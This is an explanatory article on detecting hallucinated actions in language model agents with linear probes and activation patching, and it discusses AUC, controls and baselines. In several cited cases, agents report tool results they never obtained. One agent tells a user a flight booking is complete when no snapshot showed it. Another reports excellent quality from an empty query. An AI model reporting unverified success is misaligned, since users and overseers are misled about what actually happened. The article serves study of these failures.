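# Using activation patching and linear probes to detect and explain hallucinations in language model agents

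## What does it mean for a language model agent to hallucinate?

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task step by step. At each step, the model reads the state of some environment, such as a web page, chooses an action and sees the result. An agent hallucinates when it acts on, or reports, something that is not there. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026; hereafter "the web-agent study") gives an example from the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The agent's task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3. Its prompt listed the actions possible on the page and warned, in capital letters, not to output any other. The agent responded with an instruction to type into a search field, but the list contained no such field. It did contain a link labelled "Shop", which would have opened the inventory.

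Researchers have looked inside the model for the source of errors like this one, mostly with two techniques. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses some of the numbers the model computes along the way to predict whether an error is coming. Activation patching replaces some of those numbers with the ones the model computed in another run, to see whether the output changes. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by studying its internals. Aghzal and colleagues applied both to the invented search field. They could often predict the error and often correct it, but could only partly explain it.

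### The agent loop

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) divides an agent into the language model and the harness. The harness is ordinary code that writes the model's prompt, processes the answer, carries out any actions the answer specifies, and starts again. The model only produces text. When an agent "clicks" on a link, the model writes a line describing a click and the harness carries it out.

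In each turn of the web-agent study's loop, the harness assembles a prompt from the task, up to three of the previous steps, a simplified description of the current page, and a list of available actions. The model replies with a thought of one short sentence and then an action, written as a small structured record. The record gives the type of action (such as clicking or typing), the page element to act on, and, where necessary, a value such as the words to type. The model may fill in the value and a brief explanation, but it must copy every other field from the list. The harness then performs the action on the live website, and the next turn begins with the changed page and a new list. A task lasts at most ten turns. The full sequence of observations and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

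The model turns the history *h* and the current observation *x* into an action, *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ, *x*ₜ). The environment *E* then moves to a new state that depends on that action, *E*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*E*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The next observation comes from the new state.

Agents that do not browse the web usually work through tools. A tool is a function that the harness can run for the model, such as a weather lookup, a database query, or a command that sends an email. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the tool needs, like a city or an address. The loop is otherwise the same.

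### How a hallucinated action differs from a false statement

The word "hallucination" comes from work on text generation. For example, a chatbot might give the wrong birthplace for a poet. A reader needs a source outside the conversation to catch the error, and the error has no effect on the world until somebody relies on the answer.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for agents, calls an action hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run, or the current observation. This covers clicking a button that does not exist, but not every mistake. An agent may, for example, navigate to the wrong page simply because it does not know the site. Other definitions are much wider. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey, includes flawed plans, unreliable memories and misleading messages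 between agents.

The web-agent study uses a narrower definition than either of these. It counts an action *a*ₜ as hallucinated exactly when *a*ₜ ∉ *A*ₜ, where *A*ₜ is the list of actions available at step *t*. A few lines of code can therefore check every action, without a human judge or a second language model. However, the check does not flag a click on a real but useless link, and it does flag a miscopied identifier. Zhang and colleagues mention one such error, a click on element "339" where the button's identifier was "a339". A copying error and an imagined search box may well have different causes inside the model, so anyone who looks for the cause of "hallucinated actions" under this definition could be looking for several causes at once. Aghzal and colleagues found that the most common pattern was actions aimed at elements such as Search, Explore or Find, which suited the task but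 were missing from the page.

An action is easier to check, and it also changes what the agent sees next. In one case from *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent had to message several people about their passwords in an office chat program. After messaging Mike Chen, it tried to open the conversation with Mark Johnson but wrote the click command incorrectly, so the page description still showed Mike's conversation. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

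Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested how much a single wrong value raises an agent's error rate, using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In half of the runs, the harness intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Gurram then compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs from seven models, the share of runs that ended in error rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The starting rate is so high partly because the harness listed the tools without the format of their arguments. Because the experimenter planted the wrong value, it is only a stand-in for a hallucinated argument. The scoring was also strict. A run passed only if the correct call appeared somewhere in it, so an agent whose call was altered had to notice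 that something was wrong and try again, which most did not do.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that a hallucinated tool call can trigger irreversible operations on real systems, which a false sentence cannot do by itself.

### The main kinds

The CarMax search field is an invented page element. Invented elements tend to look plausible. Another example from the web-agent study is a field labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which many car sites have but this page did not.

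Tool-calling agents can invent tools that don't exist. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for this by asking for the current time in Park Forest Village without giving the agent any tools. An agent that fails the test makes up a function, such as `get_current_time`, and often makes up its output too. A less obvious cause of the same error is renaming a tool. Qi and colleagues show a model that keeps calling a tool by its old name after the developers have renamed it, even though the new name is in the prompt.

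An agent can also call a real tool with an invented argument. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that was asked about defects at "the bonding station". It wrote an otherwise correct database query using a station identifier, BOND-1, that it had made up. The query ran without an error and returned zero rows. The agent took this to mean that there were no failures and reported that quality at the station was excellent. In fact, the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. An agent can also leave an argument out, such as the interest rate when it calls a loan calculator. This is usually a milder error because most tools reject an incomplete call.

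Finally, an agent can report a result without making the call that would produce it, or without checking what happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, gives a flight booking as an example. The agent clicked a Pay button. The browser tool's response included an instruction to take a new snapshot of the page, but the agent only waited. It then wrote that it could see a dialog reading "Payment has been completed". The next snapshot still showed the payment form. After one more click, the agent described a reservation page that no snapshot had shown, created two real calendar events with flight numbers and a reservation number, and told the user that the booking was complete.

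The model is not always the only cause of a hallucination. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool, in up to 42.5% of runs for some models. Gurram traced much of this to the harness, which accepted an action and a final answer in the same reply and then ended the run before the tool could start. A study of the model's internals alone would miss this cause.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, divide tool-call errors in a similar way: calling a function that does not exist, choosing a real function that does not suit the request, giving an invalid argument, leaving out an argument, and "tool bypass", which means answering without using the tool. They then train one detector on all five. Detectors from different teams may not be directly comparable, because one team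 may use "hallucination" to mean a failed look-up in a list and another to mean any departure from a reference answer.

### What goes on inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer first represents each token in the prompt as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the web-agent study, has 28 layers, and Healy and colleagues report activations of 3,584 numbers each for a Qwen model of that size.

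Each layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads move information sideways, from earlier columns into later ones, and a layer has many of them working in parallel. A feed-forward layer stays within one column and transforms what it finds there. (The name is unlucky, since a feed-forward layer is only one part of a layer.) Neither sort overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as

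*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁),

where *h*ₗ is a column's vector after layer *l* and *F*ₗ is everything that layer contributes. Written out over all the layers, the vector at the top is the starting vector plus a sum of contributions, one from each layer. This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, what an early layer writes can remain available to a much later one, and a researcher can ask how much each component put in.

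At the top of the last column, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next. The software that runs the model picks one of these tokens, adds it to the row as a new column, and runs the computation again for the next token. The harness receives the text once it is finished.

In the CarMax example, the entry for the "Shop" link sits at earlier token positions than the one where the model writes its action, and only attention heads can carry that information forward. The model has also seen a great deal of text about websites in training, and car sites commonly have a search box. A reasonable guess is that this general expectation outweighed the particular list, but that is a claim about specific activations and components, and it needs to be tested on them.

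### Predicting, preventing and explaining

The web-agent study uses "explain" to cover both understanding the model's internals and how useful that understanding is for improving performance. Understanding the internals may not help improve performance, and neither is the same as predicting an error.

A score predicts an error if it tends to be higher when the agent is about to make one. The score need not be related to the error's cause. Suppose that agents invent search fields mainly on pages that lack one. A classifier that detects only whether a page has a search field would then predict the error rather well, but it would not explain why the model ignores the list in its input. Linear probes are primarily tools for prediction.

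Preventing an error means changing what the agent does, preferably without spoiling actions that were already fine. One way is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. But prevention may not require any knowledge of the internals. In the CarMax example, the harness could compare each action with the list, reject any that is not on it, and ask again. This is surely the sensible engineering answer for that error, but it does not help with BOND-1 unless somebody also supplies a list of the real stations, and it does not help with an action that is on the list but foolish. The invented page element is still useful to researchers because they know for certain which actions are errors, so they can tell whether a method has found them.

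An explanation has to identify which information in the prompt mattered, which components carried it, and how their contributions together made "Search" more probable than "Shop". Activation patching helps because it tests whether a part of the model affects the output. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in a companion position paper, *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, that observing agents' behaviour can show that they fail, and when, but not what in their internal computation causes the failure. A good probe partly shares this limitation, even though it reads the model's internal activations.

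All of these internal methods require access to a model's activations, and steering and patching also require changing them during a run. Companies that offer a model only as an online service generally return just its text, so outsiders can use these methods only on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Gurram could include nine proprietary models because that work needed only logs. Healy and colleagues needed activations, so they used three open models of between 7 and 20 billion parameters. Aghzal and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models, restricted to a few basic actions, also made up page elements, so these errors are not limited to small models. If a larger model is closed, only its developer can check whether it makes up elements through the same internal mechanism as smaller models.

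## How does a linear probe read an error from a model's activations?

A linear probe takes the activation at one layer and one token, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and turns the total into a probability of error. A researcher fits the probe's weights using past outputs marked as right or wrong, and leaves the language model unchanged.

### Training a probe

Training a probe starts with a set of labelled model outputs, usually with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output. Aghzal and colleagues collected 2,071 actions from 300 runs and automatically checked each one against the list of available actions. They labelled 32.6% of the actions as hallucinated.

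The researcher also saves the model's activations. A probe normally uses just one of them, so the researcher has to choose a token position and a layer. The position matters because an activation at the last token of the prompt can reflect only the prompt, while one at the last token of the answer can reflect the answer too. In the web-agent study, each action identifies its page element in a field called the selector. Aghzal and colleagues tried three positions: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector field, and the start of the value inside that field. Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so they trained a separate probe for each position at each of the model's 28 layers, for a total of 84.

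The numbers in an activation vary on very different scales. To put them on the same scale, the researcher subtracts from each number its average over the training examples and divides by its standard deviation:

*z*ⱼ = (*h*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ) / *s*ⱼ.

The probe then computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *w* is the list of weights, *w*·*z* is the weighted sum, and *b* is a constant added to that sum. The result is called the logit, and σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. This is ordinary logistic regression. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) use exactly this form on the tool calls of 18 models.

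Suppose an activation had only two numbers, *z* = (0.9, −0.4), and training had produced *w* = (1.2, −0.8) and *b* = −0.1. The logit is 1.2 × 0.9 + (−0.8) × (−0.4) − 0.1 = 1.08 + 0.32 − 0.10 = 1.30, and *p* is about 0.79. The second weight is negative, so a low value of the second number counts as evidence of an error. The same arithmetic applies to a real activation, which has thousands of numbers.

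Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖².

The sum runs over the training examples, and *y* is the label. The loss is highest for confident mistakes. In the example above, a *p* of 0.79 gives a loss of 0.24 if the output really was an error and 1.54 if it was correct. The last term is the L2 penalty, which increases the loss when the weights are large. It matters because probes often have more weights than training examples. The web-agent study had 1,433 training actions, while each activation of a model that size has 3,584 numbers. With so few examples per weight, a linear probe can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The penalty discourages this kind of memorising, but a probe's accuracy on its own training examples is still a poor guide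 to its accuracy on new ones.

Researchers therefore set some of the data aside. Aghzal and colleagues used 70% of their runs for training, 15% for development and 15% for testing. They kept all the actions from one run in the same portion because those actions share a task and often a website. Otherwise, a probe trained on some actions from a run and tested on others could do well just by identifying the run.

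Researchers should also choose the layer using data outside the final test. If they train 28 probes and report the one with the best test score, that score is partly due to luck. Fixing the layers before seeing any results avoids this problem too. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of how benchmark construction can distort detection results, did this with layers at 60, 70, 80 and 85% of each model's depth.

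The hardest test of a probe uses a kind of task that was absent from its training data. Many probes do much worse on this test, which suggests they learned patterns specific to their training dataset.

### Scoring a probe

A probe gives each output a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to flag an output as an error. The AUC measures how well the scores separate errors from correct outputs without requiring that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output.

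The AUC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one error and one correct output, in which the probe gives the error the higher score. Suppose a probe gives three errors the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four correct outputs the scores 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The error at 0.9 scores higher than all four correct outputs, and the errors at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three. The error has the higher score in 10 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

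The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score were halved, the AUC would still be 0.83, but an alarm set at 0.5 would never go off. With the original scores, that alarm would catch two of the three errors and wrongly flag one of the four correct outputs. The AUC also does not depend on how common errors are, so it is convenient for comparing models but does not show how many false alarms a user would see.

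### The first probes for false answers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) helped start this line of work with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They built a set of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in facts from tables. For example, a true sentence gave hydrogen's atomic number as 1, and a false one used the number from another row of the table. They ran the sentences through two language models and trained a classifier to distinguish true sentences from false ones using only the activations. Each time, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe.

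At the best of the five layers tested in each model, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Sentences that the model had written itself were harder to classify. On 245 of these from OPT-6.7B, accuracy was no higher than 64% at any layer until the researchers used some of the sentences to adjust the alarm threshold, which raised the best result to 71%. The best layer for these sentences was the 28th instead of the 20th, and Azaria and Mitchell had no good explanation for the change.

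Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, switched to linear probes and to answers that the models wrote freely. They found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. When a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the most useful activation is at "Hartford" rather than at the end of the text. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the AUC was 0.71 for a probe at the last token of the text, 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, and 0.85 at the exact answer. On maths problems, moving from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.92.

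The token position a probe reads may affect the size of the signal more than its general pattern. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which covers 12 models, reports the same trends for probes just before the exact answer, at the last token of the exact answer, and at the end of the whole answer.

### Controls

A high AUC shows that the probe's scores correlate with the labels, but the probe could be using almost any difference between right and wrong outputs. Researchers run several controls to narrow down the possibilities.

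One way to check a probe is to shuffle the labels and train it again. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 86.4% accuracy on its training sentences with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones, so it was not simply memorising. A stricter version of the check measures performance on the test data, where a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) got an AUC of 0.500 this way in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. A clearly higher number would have meant that information was leaking from the training data into the test.

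However, shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe relies on a shortcut. If wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, for example, the real probe may be measuring length. Shuffling breaks the link between length and label, so the control would still score the expected 0.5.

Researchers check whether a probe relies on shortcuts by training a baseline that uses only the text. Lee and colleagues predicted errors from answer length alone, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.61 on their three datasets, far below those of their probes. Azaria and Mitchell gave the same sentences to BERT, an older and smaller language model, and trained an identical classifier on its output, which averaged 54% accuracy.

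A stronger baseline can reverse the result. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares linear probes with 33 features that need no access to the model's internals. The probes had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57, and the outside features had 0.77 to 0.83. Adding the activations to those features made the detector worse. The probes used only four layers and might have missed the best one, but when the researchers tried all 32 layers separately, the best linear probe reached only 0.53, even though they picked it using the test data. Probes evidently do not work everywhere, and the comparison with outside features shows how much better a detector could do on that data.

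The model's own output probabilities are another baseline, and they cost almost nothing. A common measure is perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ),

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at position *t*, and *T* is the number of tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. High perplexity means that the model was unsure of its wording, which often goes with being wrong.

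To study why linear probes tend to outperform a model's own answer probabilities, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared a probe with the probabilities GPT-J gave to each possible answer. The gap in accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. On yes-or-no questions taken from web searches, the probe was right 62.5% of the time and the model 61.8%. On a set of true and false factual claims, the figures were 71.0% and 50.4%. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare on two of the three datasets tested.

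The comparison also favours the probe, because the probe was trained on labelled answers and the model was not. When Liu and colleagues gave another model, GPT-2 XL, extra training on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets. This weakens the popular idea that a model "knows" the truth internally but outputs something else.

### Invented names in long answers

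Most of the early work used short answers with one fact each. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for invented names, dates and citations in answers several paragraphs long. Their probe scores each token as the model writes it.

To get labels, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities in each answer and search the web for evidence. An entity without enough evidence counted as invented. These labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the same procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Such mistakes harm the training and make the test results less certain.

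The probe reads activations about 95% of the way through the model's layers. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it, because the mistake may be in only a small part of the entity. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong. Early in training, the probe has to give a high score to every token of an invented entity, but later one high-scoring token is enough.

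Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty: perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how much they disagree. The table gives the AUC of the linear probe and of the best of these three measures.

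| Test data | Llama 3.1 8B: best uncertainty measure | Llama 3.1 8B: linear probe | Llama 3.3 70B: best uncertainty measure | Llama 3.3 70B: linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Maths problems | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

The probes were clearly the best method on long answers, but plain entropy did slightly better on short trivia answers from the smaller model. The maths results are a little surprising, since the training data contained no maths problems and wrong solutions usually contain no invented entities.

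A probe with an AUC of 0.87 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the real entities, the probe on the 70B model catches about 65% of the invented ones in long factual answers. If 100 of 1,000 entities were invented, the probe would catch about 65 of them but also flag 90 real ones, so most of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues got up to 72% by training small additions to the language model's own weights together with the probe, but this can change what the model writes. They judge that neither version is reliable enough for practical use.

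### The difference of means

There is an even simpler way to find a direction that separates errors from correct outputs. Average the activations of all the errors, average those of all the correct outputs, and subtract:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The score of a new activation *z* is δ·*z*. Suppose that the errors average (0.4, −0.2) and the correct outputs average (−0.4, 0.2). Then δ = (0.8, −0.4), and the activation from the earlier example, (0.9, −0.4), scores 0.72 + 0.16 = 0.88. The midpoint between the two averages scores zero, so this activation falls on the error side. This method doesn't require tuning a penalty or fitting weights.

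Its weakness is that it ignores noise that several numbers share. Suppose the first number in an activation is a useful signal plus some noise, and the second number is only that same noise. The second number has the same average for errors and correct outputs, so δ gives it no weight. Logistic regression can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves only the signal.

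Lee and colleagues measured how much of the detectable signal lies along δ, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The models read ready-made answers, some factual and some hallucinated, instead of writing their own. Averaged over the nine model-dataset pairs, δ alone had an AUC of 0.834, while logistic regression on the whole activation, with a strong L2 penalty, had an AUC of 0.952. When they removed δ from the activations, the AUC of logistic regression fell to 0.499, about chance.

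They conclude that a single shift in the average accounts for the vast majority of the signal. The fall to chance is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it would happen with almost any data. Once δ is removed, the errors and the correct outputs in the training data have identical averages, so logistic regression does best by setting all its weights to zero. Likewise, in the shared-noise example, removing the first number leaves nothing to detect, even though the second number had improved detection.

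The direction δ alone reached an AUC of 0.834, about three quarters of the way from chance to 0.952, so it carries most of the signal, though not nearly all of it. Much of the remaining improvement seems to come from cancelling shared noise, since a method that starts from δ and corrects for such noise reached 0.920.

The same experiments give good reason to prefer simple probes. A small neural network trained on the same activations always scored within 0.002 of logistic regression, and none of the 12 more elaborate designs Lee and colleagues tried did better. These results hold for ready-made answers, but an agent's actions are always the model's own output. In a small pilot, the direction did no better than chance (0.477) on answers the model had written itself.

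### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can find a signal that has no effect on what the model does. Later components read the residual stream through their own weights. If those weights are all insensitive to the probe direction, a change along that direction doesn't affect the output, no matter how well the direction predicts errors. Liu and colleagues make this point about probes in general, and add that a probe can also miss information that the model does use.

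A probe can detect an error from activations that did not cause it. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations from the activations of an "observer" model that reads the text but did not write it. Similarly, Obeso and colleagues' probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC when a different model had written the text. Much of what a probe detects must therefore be recoverable from the text by any sufficiently capable model that reads it.

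Even within the model that made the error, the signal can be much more widespread than the cause. Lee and colleagues found that about 200 of the thousands of numbers in an activation were enough to recover 98% of a probe's AUC, and that the most useful ones varied with the portion of data used for training. They contrast this with earlier work that changed individual neurons and found that fewer than 0.1% of them drive hallucinations. Both results can be true if a few neurons cause the error and many others change as a result. A probe would do well on either group, so we couldn't tell from its AUC which one it had found.

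## Can an agent's invented action be predicted before it is written?

Aghzal and colleagues found that an agent's invented action can often be predicted before it is written. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, and it predicted whether the next action would be a hallucination with an AUC of 0.80. The harness can catch this particular error anyway, so the result is mainly interesting as evidence of when the error arises. They take it to suggest that the model has committed to the invented action before it starts to write. But the probe may only be recognising pages and tasks on which this model tends to go wrong, which would be a much weaker finding.

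### What the model has read and written at each position

The tasks came from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark for agents on live websites. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took about seven actions per run and hallucinated about a third of them.

The list of available actions comes near the end of the prompt, followed only by a line marking the end of the list and a reminder to reply with a thought and an action. By the last token of the prompt, the model has processed all the input for this step. From the second step on, the history also includes a "verdict" on each earlier step, a term the paper does not define.

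By the second of the three probe positions, the start of the selector, the model has already written its thought and chosen an action type, such as clicking or typing. By the third, the start of the selector's value, it has often written part of the selector too. Aghzal and colleagues label these parts in their position paper's CarMax example, where the selector began with `//input[contains(@placeholder,"`, which describes a text box with a hint inside it, and the value was "Search make, model, or keyword". If the list contained no text box, the action was already wrong before the model wrote "Search".

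### How strong the early signal is

The development set had 282 actions and the test set 356. At the end of the prompt, the test AUC reached 0.80 at layer 18 (layers are numbered 0 to 27). Aghzal and colleagues show results for the two later positions only as curves. They describe the signal as much stronger at the start of the selector, even at layer 0. At the start of the value, it is strong from the first layer and improves only slightly after that.

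Aghzal and colleagues give no margin of error for the 0.80. If hallucinations are as common in the test set as in the whole dataset, the test set contains about 116 hallucinations and 240 valid actions, and a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.85. The real uncertainty is larger, because the test actions come from only about 45 runs and actions in the same run resemble each other. They also do not say whether they picked layer 18 using the development set or the test set, and using the test set would inflate the result.

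An AUC of 0.80 is well above chance, but an alarm with that AUC would still miss many hallucinated actions. If the scores of hallucinated and valid actions follow normal distributions with equal variance, an alarm that wrongly flags 10% of the valid actions would catch about 46% of the hallucinated ones.

The strong signal at layer 0 probably comes from the words the model has just written. An activation at layer 0 has passed through at most one layer of attention, so it can hold little more than which tokens are at that position and before it. For example, a thought about searching followed by the action type for typing suggests an error on any page without a search box. A classifier that read only the model's words might do nearly as well as the probe, but Aghzal and colleagues did not try one. The result at the end of the prompt is more interesting because the model has not yet written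 anything for the current step.

### What the model is about to write

Aghzal and colleagues also used the logit lens, which shows roughly what a model would write if it stopped at a middle layer. It takes that layer's activation and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's vector into next-token probabilities.

At the start of the selector's value, the lens's predictions from layers 21 to 27 settled on a few generic labels in hallucinating runs ("Search", "Enter", "Find" and "Explore") and on the right tokens for the page in valid runs. In the hallucinating runs, the leading token at layer 24 was often the Chinese word for "search", which the English word replaced in later layers.

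Part of this result was inevitable because the lens gives the model's actual prediction at the last layer, where a run about to produce "Search" must show "Search". The Chinese word is better evidence because it is unlikely to have been copied from an English page. It suggests that the model represented the general idea of searching before selecting a word for it. This fits Aghzal and colleagues' description of a model that identifies what kind of action would serve the task without connecting it to the page.

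The lens does not show that the idea of searching was present at the end of the prompt. By the time the model reaches the selector's value, it has written a whole thought, and the idea could have come from there. Using the lens at the end of the prompt would not help much, because the next token there belongs to the thought. A better test would be to train a probe at the end of the prompt to predict which element the model will invent, whereas the existing probe predicts only whether the action will be on the list. If the new probe could tell a coming "Search" from a coming "Explore" on similar pages, that would be good evidence of a plan.

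### A decision or a risky page?

The activation at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt, so the probe gives the same score to every attempt at that prompt. When the software picks tokens partly at random, the agent may invent an element on one attempt and not on another. The probe can estimate how risky a prompt is, but it can't predict which attempt will go wrong.

If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt fully determines the action, so the error is settled before the first token is written. But this is true of any deterministic program, even one that has not yet begun the relevant calculation. "Commitment" means more than this only if the activation already contains the decision and the later steps mostly carry it out.

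A probe could reach 0.80 without finding any such decision, because it could use facts about the prompt that predict errors even if the model had not yet chosen an action. For example, the model may invent search boxes when the task names a product and the page offers only menus. It may also make more errors on sites with long, messy selectors, or late in a run. An agent that has just tried an element that doesn't exist may well try another, and the prompt includes the first attempt.

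Keeping each run on one side of the data split rules out some of these shortcuts, but two runs on the same website can still end up on opposite sides. Two further checks would help, though Aghzal and colleagues report neither. One is a baseline that predicts errors from the text of the prompt. The other is an AUC calculated only from pairs of actions within the same task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks can't raise the probe's score.

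Steering along the direction found at the end of the prompt corrected some of the invented actions. This causal evidence makes it less likely that the probe found something the model doesn't use. But steering could also have corrected those actions by changing the model's representation of what the page offers, rather than a decision to invent an action. The probes also did much worse after a small change to the prompt's format, which would be odd if they had found a general decision to invent something.

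### Predicting correct answers from the question alone

Research on question answering suggests what AUC to expect when no plan is involved. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, including the one in the web-agent study. They saved the activation at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and marked the answer right or wrong. They computed a difference-of-means probe from general trivia questions and tested it on other subjects without retraining.

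They compared it with two other methods. One was a text-only classifier trained on the same trivia results, using a numerical summary of each question from a separate OpenAI model. It had no access to the activations of the model that answered. The other was to ask the answering model for its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test questions | Text-only classifier | Model's stated confidence | Probe |
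|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| School maths word problems | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

An AUC of about 0.8 before the model has written anything is therefore not unusual for this model. In question answering, the probe seems to measure how well the model knows the subject, rather than whether it has committed to a wrong answer. In the examples given by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the highest scores among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B got right were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the lowest scores among those it got wrong was for the wrestler Yokozuna. Scores were even lower when models replied "I don't know" than when they gave ordinary wrong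 answers, which fits this reading.

On trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The comparison slightly favors the classifier, because the probe's difference of averages is a simpler method than logistic regression. Still, it shows that a classifier can reach a high AUC without looking inside the model, as long as the test questions resemble the training questions. The web agent's test set does resemble its training set, since both use the same collection of tasks and the same prompt format.

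The text-only classifier did much worse on most new subjects, while the probe still did well on three of the five. The activations evidently contain information about the model's own abilities that the text alone doesn't. But the directions learned from the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal, which suggests that some relied on cues specific to one dataset.

### How much comes from the question

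Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to separate what a probe learns about the model from what it learns about the question. They trained a classifier on the output of a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. An encoder this small contains few of the answers and no information about Llama, yet the classifier's AUC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

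A probe could predict errors by recognizing the kind of question, because some kinds are easier than others. A model may be good at science and bad at history. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing. Some datasets also list only one of several correct answers, so a model that gives another is marked wrong, and this happens more in some subjects than in others.

The effect was strongest on ParaRel, a set of factual questions. A small neural network trained on Llama's activations had an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the text encoder. When Seo and colleagues split the questions so that no subject appeared in both training and testing, the AUC fell to 0.70 for the activations and 0.58 for the text encoder. Most of the original success came from recognising the subject, but the activations' advantage grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues treat this advantage as the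 model's awareness of its own knowledge. It is only an approximate measure, because AUCs aren't additive and a small encoder may not capture everything about a question that a larger model does.

The equivalent test for the web agent would use websites that were absent from the probe's training data. If the AUC stayed near 0.80, that would be evidence that the probe has learned more than which sites are risky. If it fell to about 0.60, most of the probe's above-chance performance would come from recognizing the sites.

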